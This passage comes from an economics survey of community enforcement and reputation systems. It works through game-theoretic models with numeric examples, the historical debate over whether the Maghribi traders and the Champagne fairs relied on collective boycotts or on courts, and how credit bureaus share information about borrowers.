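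Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, reduce such a record to a single mark that only one later partner sees. Each person plays once when young and once when old, and gets the mark for defecting against a cooperator. Some people are honest, and they cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones. The rest are selfish and always defect when old, since they have no future to protect. With g = 0.5, no selfish young person cooperates if a third or fewer of the population are honest. If at least half are honest, every selfish young person cooperates with unmarked partners. Even a one-mark record can lead selfish people to cooperate, but only if there are enough honest people to make a clean record worth having.

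### Records that players edit themselves

So far, players have had no control over what their records show. In practice, restaurants sometimes bribe customers to remove bad reviews from Yelp. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies players who can erase the signal from each of their actions before anyone else sees it, but cannot invent good signals. Later partners see the remaining signals, but not how many deals the player has made or when each signal arose.

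Pei proves that players who expect to stay long enough almost always defect, even though a longer stay would seem to give them more reason to cooperate and collect good signals. A player can always defect, erase the evidence and keep her present record, so her prospects never get worse. To persuade her to cooperate, the community must improve her prospects each time by enough to make up for what she loses by not defecting. But no record can bring her more than the highest payoff in the game, so once she has the best possible record, she has no further reason to cooperate.

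With g = 0.5 and l = 1, payoffs range from −1 to 1.5, and cooperating lowers a player's payoff for that period by at least 0.5. If a player gives next period's payoff a weight of 0.95, Pei's proof implies that she cooperates at most 95 times on average, however long she stays. That is at most 9.5 percent of periods if she stays for 1,000 on average, and less than 1 percent if she stays for 10,000.

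Players who stay for only a short time do not cooperate either, because they leave too soon to benefit from it. Pei finds an equilibrium with some cooperation when lifetimes are in between. Juniors, who have never cooperated, always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Seniors, who have cooperated at least once, defect against everyone. A junior accepts being cheated now to become a senior and cheat others later. If everyone stays much longer, nearly all players are seniors, and a new senior would meet too few juniors to make up for having been cheated.

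This arrangement works only when actions are strategic substitutes, so that juniors give up less by cooperating with seniors, who will cheat them, than by cooperating with other juniors. When actions are complements, Pei shows that players cannot sustain any cooperation once their private payoffs differ slightly. Clark and colleagues and Heller and Mohlin found the opposite for first-order records that players cannot edit.

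Pei's results still hold if erasing a signal has a small cost, such as a bribe. But they depend on partners not knowing how many deals a player has made. If a platform showed that number next to the reviews, customers could see how many deals were missing from the record, and Pei's proof would no longer apply.

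## Did the Maghribi traders punish cheats collectively?

The Maghribi traders are the best-known historical example of community enforcement. They were Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know them almost entirely through the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat, or Old Cairo. People left old papers there because they might contain the name of God, and members of this synagogue also left many business letters. Moshe Gil, one of the two main editors of the letters, published 818 documents about known traders. Most are letters between merchants and agents, and only 26 are court documents.

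A merchant in Fustat could sell goods in Palermo without making the voyage by sending them to a trader who lived there. But that trader could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, neglect the goods, or disappear with them. About three quarters of these arrangements were what historians call formal friendships, in which two traders handled each other's goods without pay.

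### Why refuse to hire a cheat?

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. No member would hire an agent who had cheated any other member. If the cheat later employed agents himself, those agents could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

In Greif's model, merchants hire agents for a wage. An agent who could earn just as much elsewhere would lose nothing by stealing, so merchants have to pay him more than he could earn outside the trade. Suppose that outside work pays 1 per period, that an agent can steal goods worth 5 instead of taking his wage, and that δ is again 0.95. Each period, a merchant and an honest agent have a 10 percent chance of parting for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a bankruptcy. An unemployed agent with a good name has a 50 percent chance of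 finding a new merchant each period.

If all merchants shun cheats, an agent who steals gets 5 now and 1 in every later period. Those later payments are worth 19 today, so his job must be worth at least 24 to keep him honest, and a wage of 1.22 is enough. If only the victim shuns him, he will soon work for another merchant, and keeping him honest takes a wage of 3.29. The premium over the 1 he would earn without such a job is then about ten times as high, and some trade would no longer be worth the expense.

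Merchants as a group therefore gain from a boycott, but each merchant needs a reason to take part. Suppose a merchant considers hiring a cheat whom everyone else refuses. If the two later part for reasons unrelated to cheating, the cheat returns to outside work permanently, whereas an agent with a good name would soon find another merchant. The job is therefore worth less to the cheat, which gives him less reason to be honest in it. To keep him honest, the merchant would have to pay him 1.58 per period, which is 0.36 more than an agent with a good name would need.

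| Agent | Lowest wage that keeps him honest |
|---|---|
| Has a good name, and all merchants would shun him for cheating | 1.22 |
| All other merchants already shun him | 1.58 |
| Has a good name, but works for a known cheat | 1.74 |
| Only the victim would shun him for cheating | 3.29 |

A merchant would refuse to hire the cheat even if he thought him no more dishonest by nature than anyone else. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, stresses that all agents in the model are equally prone to cheat, so the boycott works by disciplining agents, without screening out dishonest ones. Nobody has to punish merchants who break the boycott, whereas traders must do so under the rule that Milgrom and colleagues proposed.

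A known cheat also has to pay his own agents more, because they can steal from him without damaging their reputations. This penalty affects only agents who are also merchants. Greif found that 71 percent of Maghribi traders acted in both roles, compared with 21 percent of traders in Genoa in the mid-twelfth century.

The boycott depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they expect others to go on hiring a cheat, he costs no more to hire than any other agent, and they have no reason to refuse him. Greif believes that the Maghribis expected collective punishment and the Genoese did not, and that their different cultures partly explain this. His model allows both outcomes, so only the documents can show which occurred.

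The model also doesn't fit every detail of Maghribi trade. Formal friends earned no wage, so the premium has to stand for the value of the services they received in return. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) models these friendships directly, with punishments closer to those the traders used.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account almost entirely. They argue that no letter he cites shows a coalition operating and that the traders relied on courts. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, reread the letters and accepts much of their criticism. She still finds that the business community, as a group, helped to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed.

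### How far word travelled

About 15 percent of the content of the traders' letters concerns other traders' behaviour, according to a count by Goldberg that Greif cites. Only reports of transactions take up more space.

Such letters quickly hurt Samhun ben Da'ud, a trader in Qayrawan in Tunisia. He had asked Joseph ibn Awkal in Fustat to pay two of Samhun's creditors there. Joseph, who thought Samhun owed him a larger share of some profits, neither paid them nor told them of the request. The creditors then wrote letters condemning Samhun, who complained that these had reached everyone and were ruining his reputation.

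Edwards and Ogilvie object that only people in Fustat and Qayrawan are known to have heard of the affair. They doubt that news could reach the whole community fast enough to deter anyone, given that two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Greif replies that Fustat and Qayrawan were the traders' two main centres, and that merchants did not need to hear of every offence, only to be able to ask about an agent before hiring him. In his model this is enough. Slow news lets a cheat get a few more jobs before the boycott begins, which weakens the deterrent but does not remove it.

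False news is a more serious problem. Samhun had tried to pay his debts, and people condemned him anyway. Another agent, Musa ben Hisda, reproached a merchant for believing slander about him. Greif wrote in 1993 that traders shunned a cheat until he compensated his victim. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that under that rule, merchants could profit from false accusations. The letters leave little doubt that traders shared information about misconduct, but much of that information was disputed even at the time.

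### Who stopped dealing with the accused?

Greif's main example is Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. In March 1055 Abun complained to Hayyim ben Ammar in Alexandria that people kept bringing up, whatever the topic, that he had "consumed" the money of a Maghribi elder. The rumoured sum had grown to 1,000 dinars. Hayyim was ashamed to receive Abun's letters, and Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat, had stopped answering them. In Greif's original account, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with Abun and resumed them only after he had paid compensation.

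Edwards and Ogilvie published a translation of the whole letter to show that it contains little of this. Abun does not say that the elder was a trader, and he mentions inheritances and debts to the authorities. He refers to what someone had heard "in the court of the Head", which Edwards and Ogilvie take to mean a court of law. Nahray is the only person known to have broken off contact, and he was doing business with Abun again within four years. Sicily comes up only in Hayyim's full name, which indicates that his family was from Palermo. Abun does not mention compensation in any of his seven surviving letters.

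Greif answers several of these points well. The word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. In another letter, Abun wrote that nobody "in these lands" would join him in trading ventures. Goldberg concluded in her dissertation that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or finding associates.

Greif relies on Gil to show that the victim was a trader. Gil identified the money as the estate of a Sicilian merchant who had died in Jerusalem. But Greif writes in a footnote to his reply that this merchant was Hayyim's father. If so, Hayyim and his brothers in Sicily were probably heirs to the missing money, and their shunning of Abun would have been bilateral punishment, because he had cheated their own family. Nahray's silence and Abun's later trouble finding partners are better evidence for community enforcement, although Abun does not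 give a reason for this trouble.

Several people acted at once against Yahya ben Musa, a trader in al-Mahdiyya in Tunisia, whom Ya'qub ibn Allan of Fustat had accused of withholding money. Around 1040 a power of attorney for use against Yahya arrived from Egypt. Yahya wrote that people turned hostile and that "whoever owed the old man anything conspired to keep it from me", meaning his late father. Edwards and Ogilvie note that it took a legal document to set this off, that the debts belonged to the father's estate, and that a judge stopped the affair. Greif replies that Yahya was liable for his father's obligations, and that the document and the hostility both arose from the same quarrel over agency.

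Greif seems right about the quarrel, so people with no part in it did punish Yahya for it. But they gained by doing so, because they kept money they owed, whereas a merchant who joins a boycott can lose a good agent. These two cases show that an accused trader could lose business or money because of people he had not harmed, but not how many people took part or whether any of them turned down a profitable deal.

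### A whole community, or a circle of associates?

Two other letters bear on whether traders feared the community as a whole. In one, written from Palermo around 1050, Maymun ben Khalfa defended a local agent whom Nahray had accused. He said that the agent was not at fault and that the conflict worried everyone. In Greif's model, they worried because an agent has less reputation to protect once a merchant of Nahray's standing treats him as a cheat, which makes him riskier for everyone, including people who believe him innocent. Edwards and Ogilvie think the man was the merchants' official representative in Palermo, who stored goods and arranged payments for all of them, so any doubt about him would naturally cause concern. Greif says that Maymun calls him only "our respectable elder" in the original text. Greif's model fits the letter, but so would ordinary concern for a colleague, and Maymun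 does not mention a boycott.

Khalluf ben Musa, also in Palermo, sold pepper belonging to his associate Yeshu'a ben Isma'il at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with Yeshu'a although he was about to end their dealings. Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that he wanted an easy parting, and cite a later lawsuit between the two men. Greif says that the suit came twelve years later and was about something else. Khalluf wrote that he expected his reward from God, so his real motive is uncertain. In the same letter he told Yeshu'a that he would never have become his partner "had I listened to what people say". He had gone ahead despite hearing bad reports, which is hard to reconcile with a strict boycott, even if he later regretted it.

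The two sides also disagree about how closed the group was. Greif wrote in 1989 that each coalition merchant "will employ only member agents". Edwards and Ogilvie, who quote this definition, found many exceptions, including partnerships with Muslims and a merchant who, in one historian's words, had "a whole army of Jewish and Muslim agents".

Greif now says that his theory implies few dealings with outsiders rather than none. An outsider whom no other member would hire has as little to lose as a known cheat, so in the example above he would also cost 1.58. A merchant would employ him only if he brought in at least 0.36 more per period than a member. Greif counted at most ten Muslims in all the references that Edwards and Ogilvie give. The letters name at least 550 Maghribi agents and partners, so the Muslims amount to under 2 percent of that number. In Genoa, at least 18 percent of the value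 that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164 went with non-Genoese agents.

The exceptions rule out the 1989 definition, but the low share of Muslims fits the looser version. The contrast with Genoa is weaker than it looks, because the Muslims differed in religion from their Jewish partners, while the foreigners who worked with the Genoese could be fellow Christians. A fairer comparison would include Jewish traders from other communities, and Greif concedes that it is sometimes hard to tell whether an Arabic-speaking Jewish trader was a Maghribi. The traders often wrote of *ashabuna*, "our associates", which Goldberg took to mean Arab Jewish traders in general.

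In their *Economic History Review* article, Edwards and Ogilvie had come to accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements, but they still denied that it was exclusive or had clear boundaries. Greif considers this so close to his own view that little disagreement remains. Such a web differs from a coalition, however, because a cheat who loses his associates may still find work with merchants outside their circle. Bernstein (2019) took up this idea of a network in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, using more than 200 letters to study how ties between merchants might have supported trade without the law.

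The documents therefore support the view that a cheat's wider circle of associates punished him. Most of the letters are consistent with a boycott by all Maghribi traders, but none records one.

### How much the traders relied on courts

Edwards and Ogilvie list many ways the traders used the law. Jewish courts drew up partnership deeds, appointed people to collect debts and certified accounts. A merchant from Qayrawan had all his dead partner's letters certified, in three copies, to support a claim for money. In some disputes the Muslim authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Gil concluded that nearly all the traders' business associations were based on a court deed.

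Greif replied in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that most of these examples come from the compulsory settling of dead traders' estates and have nothing to do with keeping agents honest. He later counted at most four court disputes between Maghribis over agency in the sources Edwards and Ogilvie cite, all in Jewish courts. In Gil's main collection of 745 documents, Greif found three court documents about agency disputes and three more that might be related to one, together 0.8 percent of the collection. Goldberg found that legal action of any kind takes up about 1 percent of the text of merchants' letters.

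Such small shares don't prove that courts mattered little. Most of the collection is letters, so court papers would be rare even if traders sued often. If the threat of a lawsuit kept agents honest, there would also be few disputes to record, as Greif points out.

His comparisons between kinds of court case are more convincing. Thirteen cases concern the estates of agents who died abroad and only six may be disputes over agency, although each trader left one estate and worked with many agents. Another collection contains 105 legal documents about partnerships. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and at most three of these involve a trade dispute. The other 70 concern local business and crafts, and 22 of these involve one. People who left papers in the same storeroom evidently went to court over business, but seldom over overseas trade.

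Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the surviving papers are a biased sample. Muslim courts wrote in Arabic script, and the custom of depositing papers applied to Hebrew script, so lawsuits in Muslim courts may have left no trace. Greif replies that Jews in this period still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. He also points out that many papers in Arabic script survive in the storeroom anyway, including Muslim court papers about debts, estates and real estate, because people cleared out old documents without sorting them. He adds that traders wrote to each other about everything that affected their business and would surely have mentioned suing an agent. Greif's reply is fairly convincing. Some cases must be missing, but it is hard to see why disputes over agents would have vanished when other kinds survived.

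There were also good reasons not to sue. Under Jewish law, an unpaid agent was generally not liable for losses if he had followed his instructions. Jewish courts awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments, and they struggled to reach people who had moved away. Yahuda ben Musa of Alexandria formed a partnership around 1075 with a man who then sent him neither accounts nor money. Yahuda took legal action only in 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat. Goldberg concluded in her dissertation that the merchant community, rather than the legal system, did much of the enforcement, particularly over agency.

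Yet courts worked partly through reputation. Ya'qub had appealed to the court in Fustat several times without getting his money from Yahya. In a further appeal, he threatened to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". A legal document turned Yahya's neighbours against him, and Yahya hoped a judge would clear his name. The court could not force him to pay, but people took its documents seriously when deciding whom to trust. Greif agrees that courts made cheating public, and Milgrom and colleagues assign much the same role to the judges at the Champagne fairs.

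## Did medieval judges keep records of merchants who cheated?

In Milgrom and colleagues' model, the judge hears complaints, awards damages and keeps a list of people who refuse to pay them, but he cannot seize goods or jail anyone.

The model's assumptions make honest trade as hard as possible. No two traders ever meet twice, and nothing a trader does can affect how his later partners behave, even indirectly. Victims therefore cannot retaliate, and even if cheating spreads from one trader to another, it never reaches the trader who started it. Under these conditions, everyone cheats in every deal unless there is a judge.

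### The judge's list

With the judge, each deal goes through six steps:

1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee, Q, to ask about the other. The judge says only whether that person has an unpaid judgment. Both traders learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. The two traders play the prisoner's dilemma.
3. A trader who paid the fee may complain to the judge, which costs him C.
4. If the complainant was honest and his partner cheated, the judge orders the partner to pay him J.
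5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which may be more than J if he has to sell land or send money a long way.
6. If he refuses, the judge puts him on the list permanently.

Traders deal honestly if both have asked and neither is on the list. Otherwise they both defect, which amounts to refusing the deal.

Suppose again that g = 0.5, l = 1 and δ = 0.95. The fee is 0.1, a complaint costs 1, and the judge awards 2. Raising and sending the money uses up a fifth of what the cheat gives up, so he has to part with 2.5. Each trader then faces four decisions:

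| Decision | Worthwhile if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a partner | Q ≤ 1 | Costs 0.1 and allows a deal worth 1 |
| Deal honestly | f(J) ≥ g | Cheating gains 0.5 and then costs 2.5 |
| Complain about a cheat | J ≥ C | Costs 1 and brings in 2 |
| Pay the judgment | f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) | Paying costs 2.5, refusing costs 17.1 |

A cheat who refuses to pay loses 17.1, because nobody will trade with a person on the list and he gives up 0.9 in every future period. Any award between 1 and about 13.7 would work in this example. A smaller award would not make complaining worthwhile for the victim. If the award were larger, the cheat would rather give up trading than pay, and the victim, knowing this, would not complain.

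The arrangement works at any discount factor above 0.58. The cost of complaining sets this limit, since 0.36 would be enough if complaints were free. Milgrom and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and the victim receives only half of what the cheat pays. Traders are still honest if the discount factor is at least 0.9. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so traders pay the fee but never pay for complaints or judgments. In the first example, this leaves each trader with 0.9 per period.

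### What a trader has to know

A trader needs only a yes or no answer about his partner. Under the rule that Milgrom and colleagues proposed for traders without a judge, he would also have to know whom his partner had cheated, when, and what the victim had done before. The answer is the same for someone who cheated and then paid the judgment as for someone who never cheated. The judge only has to investigate the deals people complain about.

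The list also gives people a selfish reason to supply and use information. Victims report cheats because they expect compensation. Traders pay the fee to check their partners because a trader who hasn't paid cannot complain if he is cheated, and a partner who knows this will cheat him.

The judge in the model never makes a mistake. If a real judge sometimes believed false accusations, large awards would encourage them. With an award of 13, a false complaint that cost 1 would be profitable if it succeeded more than once in 13 attempts. With an award of 2, it would have to succeed more than half the time. Small awards also limit the harm to an honest trader whom the judge wrongly condemns, since he can pay 2.5 and go on trading.

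### A judge who takes bribes

Suppose the judge demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report him for an unpaid judgment if he refuses. The trader cannot warn anyone, and the judge is sure to carry out his threat.

Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which traders refuse. Each expects that if he pays once, the judge will take all his profits from then on. Someone who pays therefore has no future to protect, and the best he can do is cheat his present partner, for a gain of 1.5 less the fee of 0.1. Even a tiny bribe would leave him with at most 1.4. If he refuses, he misses today's deal but keeps future trade worth 17.1. In general, traders refuse if

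g ≤ (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is 16.2 in the example, far above the temptation of 0.5. A trader who refuses also stays away for that period and pays no fee, so the judge loses income by making the threat.

But the judge's fees protect traders only as long as the traders expect one bribe to lead to another. If they thought the judge would ask for only one bribe, they would pay up to 0.9 to save today's deal.

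Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to hide a cheat's record than to stop him from demanding bribes from honest traders, and they do not solve this problem. An honest trader loses by paying a bribe, but a cheat and a corrupt judge both gain, at the expense of an unsuspecting stranger. In the paper's numerical example, the two traders in a deal pay the judge at most 0.2 in fees between them. A cheat with a hidden record could make 1.4 by cheating again, so he could offer the judge several times what the judge earns honestly from the deal.

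### Who judged merchants at the Champagne fairs?

Milgrom and colleagues thought that many features of their model matched the Champagne fairs. They conceded that merchants there did not have to ask a judge about each partner, but said that the fairs admitted only merchants in good standing, who had therefore paid any judgments against them. They cited no case of a merchant looking up a partner's record.

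Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges at the fairs. The fair-wardens, whom they say the model wrongly treats as private judges, were officials appointed by the counts of Champagne from the 1170s on. By the 1220s the wardens were registering contracts and hearing complaints from unpaid creditors, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal their decisions to higher courts, and also often sued in town and church courts. A priory in Provins that held jurisdiction for one week of the autumn fair had so much business that its court sat until midnight on the last day.

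The 1990 paper is slightly less wrong about this than its critics suggest. It allows that a judge might be a local official, and that a lord might appoint the judges and tax the deals they registered. But it also describes merchants as developing their law "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts", which does not fit Champagne.

The nearest thing to the judge's list was the fair-ban, which the wardens used against absent debtors after about 1260. At a creditor's request, they wrote to the authorities in the town where the debtor was staying. After at least three letters, they could threaten to exclude that town's merchants from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they pursued a Florentine in London over a debt of 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. London's mayor decided that the Florentine owed nothing, and the wardens then threatened the merchants of London, not those of Florence.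 The ban punished merchants whose courts had failed to act, and Edwards and Ogilvie take this as evidence against Greif's theory that the fairs relied on merchant communities answering for their members' debts.

Bans were also slow and easy to evade. London once stalled the wardens for seven years, and merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. There is no evidence that anyone used bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, by which time the fairs had been flourishing for eighty years.

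Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid in those years because a debtor would either face the courts on returning or lose the best market in Europe by staying away. This is nearly the same calculation as in the last row of the table. The value of future trade probably kept many merchants honest, but this was not community enforcement, because officials carried out the punishment and other merchants did not have to know about the debt or turn the debtor away. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal reputation must also have played some part, but the court documents contain little evidence of it.

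*Global economic governance during the middle ages* (Sgard, 2015) also attributes the fairs' success to their jurisdiction. People expected contracts made there to hold across Europe, through a mixture of agreements and power struggles with distant authorities. Reprisals were a serious threat because the French king had political leverage and merchants needed access to the fairs. But the king's leverage can explain little of the fairs' early success, since the counts ruled Champagne almost independently until it passed to the French crown in 1285.

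Sgard adds that merchants had to bargain with the fairs' rulers for protection against extortion. The counts, who earned a lot from the fairs, mostly treated visitors well, much as the fee-earning judge does in the model, but the kings of France did not. In 1291 Philip IV had Italian merchants arrested and freed them only when they agreed to pay large sums. The crown made them pay again in 1292, 1295, 1297, 1303 and 1311. In January 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Some of the merchants could then no longer pay their debts, so the authorities banned them from the fairs.

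Tax revenue from five of the six fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and about 1,760 around 1310. These figures support Edwards and Ogilvie's view that royal policy caused the decline, though some historians think it began in the 1260s. The king wanted money and control of Flanders, and the prospect of losing revenue from the fairs did not restrain him. Fee income can keep a record keeper honest only if he cannot gain more by abusing his position.

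### Did merchants have a law of their own?

The dispute extends beyond Champagne. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that by the end of the eleventh century most trade in Europe followed the "law merchant", a uniform set of rules that merchants had developed themselves. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, separates this idea into the claims that merchant law was the same everywhere, was independent of other law, and came from custom. Historians have found virtually no evidence of a universal customary law. In the Middle Ages the term "law merchant" appeared only in England, where it nearly always meant special procedures for merchants' lawsuits.

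Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, traces the most widespread commercial rules to contracts and statutes. Customs usually changed as they spread from place to place, but this did not hamper trade, because brokers and other intermediaries helped foreign merchants deal with local rules. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens adds that merchants had little need for a special law because local governments protected their legal rights. *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* (2012) describes merchants at St Ives who often sued in the fair's court, a local court that heard all kinds of cases and followed formal procedures and traditional methods of proof.

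Some defenders claim more modestly that merchant law was largely customary and essentially the same everywhere. Dyble accepts that merchants' practices gradually shaped the law, but objects that this does not show a separate body of merchant law ever existed.

Another defence is that the threat of a boycott may have worked so well that merchants rarely had to carry it out. Masten and Prüfer (2014) suggest this in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, where they found "surprisingly thin documentary support" for the claim that merchants obeyed judges for fear of ostracism. This is possible in general but unconvincing for Champagne, where creditors pursued some debtors for years. Merchants had plenty of defaulters to boycott, yet the known responses are lawsuits, letters and official bans.

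Milgrom and colleagues have a better defence in their own paper, where they say that the model does not describe any particular place or date. They prove that a judge with no police could keep traders honest if the traders were patient enough and his services cheap enough, and the proof does not depend on what happened in Champagne. But if the model does not describe the fairs, the fairs are not evidence that such a system has worked in practice. Modern credit bureaus, which sell lenders information about borrowers, match the model more closely.

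### Gossip for small deals, courts for large ones

Reputation and courts operated side by side at the fairs, and Masten and Prüfer model how the two interact. In their model, traders differ in location, knowledge or culture, and the more they differ, the less likely they are to meet or to hear about each other's conduct. Deals between distant traders may be worth more or less than deals between neighbours, depending on the goods and the cost of transport. Traders refuse to deal with anyone they hear cheated in his last deal. A court can award damages, but it knows less about the trade than other merchants do and may fail to recognise a valid claim.

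Gossip works best for small deals, because the gain from cheating grows with the size of the deal while the business that a cheat later loses does not. Courts work best for large deals, because small ones are not worth a lawsuit. In one example, cheating brings in 40 percent more than honest trade, a court upholds 45 percent of valid claims, damages are 1.5 times the honest profit, and suing costs 1. A victim will sue only if the honest profit was at least 1.48. If gossip costs a cheat 0.4 in lost business, it will deter him only if the honest profit is no more than 1. Deals with an honest profit between 1 and 1.48 will not take place, because gossip is too weak to protect them and a lawsuit costs too much.

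Gossip can also help deter cheating when a court is unreliable. If the court upheld only one valid claim in five and being sued cost the cheat 1, lawsuits alone would deter cheating in deals with an honest profit of up to 10. If gossip still cost him 0.4, that limit would rise to 14.

Courts, however, make gossip a weaker deterrent. A merchant who hears that someone is a cheat may still make a large deal with him, knowing that she can sue. The cheat therefore loses less business than he would without courts, and has less reason to be honest in small deals that nobody would take to court. Fudenberg and Wolitzky also found that community enforcement is better suited to low stakes, but in their model the alternative was a fixed partnership.

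The two papers also give different reasons why state courts eventually took over. Milgrom and colleagues think it became cheaper to seize a debtor's property than to keep every trader informed. Masten and Prüfer point out that English royal courts already had the power to enforce contracts in the twelfth century but chose not to hear disputes over private agreements. They suggest the cause was a change in trade. From about 1180, shipbuilders made larger, safer ships, and the biggest soon carried about twice as much as before. Long-distance trade became more valuable, which at first favoured merchant communities and later favoured courts.

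This may be true of overseas trade, but it does not explain the Champagne fairs. They depended on overland transport, and the counts of Champagne were already appointing wardens in the 1170s, before the new ships appeared.

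## Do credit bureaus make borrowers repay?

Like the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, a credit bureau informs people about those they may deal with but cannot seize anyone's property. Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist, founded an early American forerunner, the Mercantile Agency, in New York in 1841. He had failed in business in the panic of 1837, according to a book excerpt published by Bunk.

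### Reports for sale

Wholesalers who sold goods on credit to distant shopkeepers had already tried other ways of checking on them. The magazine Financial History (2017) recounts that Baring Brothers, a large European firm, paid full-time employees to travel around the United States gathering information, which most American businesses could not afford to do. Some New York wholesalers formed a Merchants Vigilance Association and hired one man to travel and write reports, but this soon ended. Tappan spread the cost more widely by selling subscriptions door to door, and he recruited local correspondents across the country. Many were lawyers, and the agency gave them debt-collection work in return. The agency thus gave people a reason to write warnings that mostly helped others, a reason the eleventh-century merchants had lacked.

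The correspondents described a merchant's business, property, habits and character, and the agency showed their reports only to subscribers. In 1859 it published its first Reference Book, a printed volume of ratings. That year, according to SNAC's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc*, Robert Graham Dun became sole owner, and the firm took the name R. G. Dun & Company.

Merchants objected that strangers were secretly judging them. Two Ohio merchants named Beardsley sued Tappan for libel, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1870. A year later, New York's highest court ruled in a suit against the rival Bradstreet agency. It held that the law protected an honest report made in confidence to a subscriber with an interest in the merchant, but not one that the agency sent to all its subscribers, so warning more lenders increased an agency's legal risk.

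People in the trade believed that such records made customers more careful. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) quotes a 1949 manual for American retailers that makes this claim. But the reports could have reduced bad debts through screening alone.

### Why would a lender help its rivals?

A lender that tells its rivals which of its customers are reliable may lose those customers. Pagano and Jappelli (1993) argued in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* that lenders are more willing to share information when borrowers move around a lot, because each lender then sees more applicants whom only its rivals know. Lenders are less willing when they fear that new lenders will use the information to compete with them.

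Rising defaults led Guatemala's three main microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, to overcome this fear in 2001 and form a bureau called Crediref. *The Supply- and Demand-Side Impacts of Credit Market Information*, by de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2009), describes its rules. Only lenders that contribute information may consult the bureau, and a file does not name the lender that made each loan. Smaller lenders joined later, bringing the total to 14.

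Lenders may also be tempted to lie. If a bank convinces its rivals that a good customer is a bad risk, the customer cannot leave and the bank can charge him more. Padilla and Pagano note that outsiders can check a report of a default more easily than a judgement about a borrower's quality. This may be why bureaus in all 30 countries with bureaus collected reports of defaults, while those in only 18 also collected other information about borrowers. In 19 of 46 countries, banks had to report to a public register. Governments had mostly set up these registers where no private bureau existed.

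### Can lenders share too much?

Padilla and Pagano argue that a bureau may deter default better if it records only defaults. In their model, two banks compete for borrowers, some of whom are able while the rest always default. Suppose that 90 of 100 borrowers are able, and that an able borrower's project succeeds 80 percent of the time. Each borrower takes two loans of 100, one after the other, and repays only if the project succeeds. For simplicity, suppose the banks pay nothing for the money they lend, so they only need to get it back.

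At first the banks cannot tell borrowers apart. Before the second loan, each bank learns which of its own customers are able. Competition for new customers leaves the banks with no profit over the two loans together. An able borrower then owes these amounts:

| What the banks share | First loan | Second loan, if he repaid the first | Second loan, if he defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 | 139 | 139 |
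| Defaults only | 125 | 125 | 194 |
| Everything | 139 | 125 | 125 |

If the banks share no information, a rival cannot tell which of another bank's customers are able, so it would have to charge 139 to break even. The borrower's own bank can therefore charge him almost as much. If the banks share everything, the rival knows that the borrower is able and would lend to him for 125 even after a default, which he can blame on bad luck.

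If the banks share only defaults, the rival sees 28 defaulters, of whom 18 are able and ten are not. It would have to charge them 194 to break even. The borrower's own bank knows that he is able, but it can charge him almost 194 because nobody else will lend to him for less. Defaulting on the first loan adds 69 to what he owes on the second.

Borrowers decide how hard to work before they take the first loan, and their effort affects both projects. If a successful project yields 250, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth 2.36 to an able borrower when the banks share nothing or everything. It is worth 2.92 when they share only defaults, so he works harder. Fewer borrowers then default, and banks can charge less. The penalty for defaulting can be too strong, making borrowers put more effort into the projects than they are worth. The banks could soften it by also revealing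 that some randomly chosen borrowers are able.

This argument depends on banks competing away their profits before they know their customers. In an earlier model by the same two economists, banks keep those profits, and sharing information about borrowers' quality makes borrowers work harder because their own bank can no longer overcharge them. The argument also assumes that a full file reveals a borrower's ability perfectly. Real files are less reliable, so lenders would still hold a default against someone with an otherwise good file, though probably less than if they saw only the default.

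### What happened when lenders could check

Comparisons between countries do not settle whether bureaus make borrowers repay. *The Effect of Borrower Information Sharing on Delinquencies* summarises a study of 39 countries, which found more lending where lenders shared information but mixed evidence on defaults. Lenders with more information may lend to people they would otherwise have refused, so defaults may not fall even if every borrower becomes more careful.

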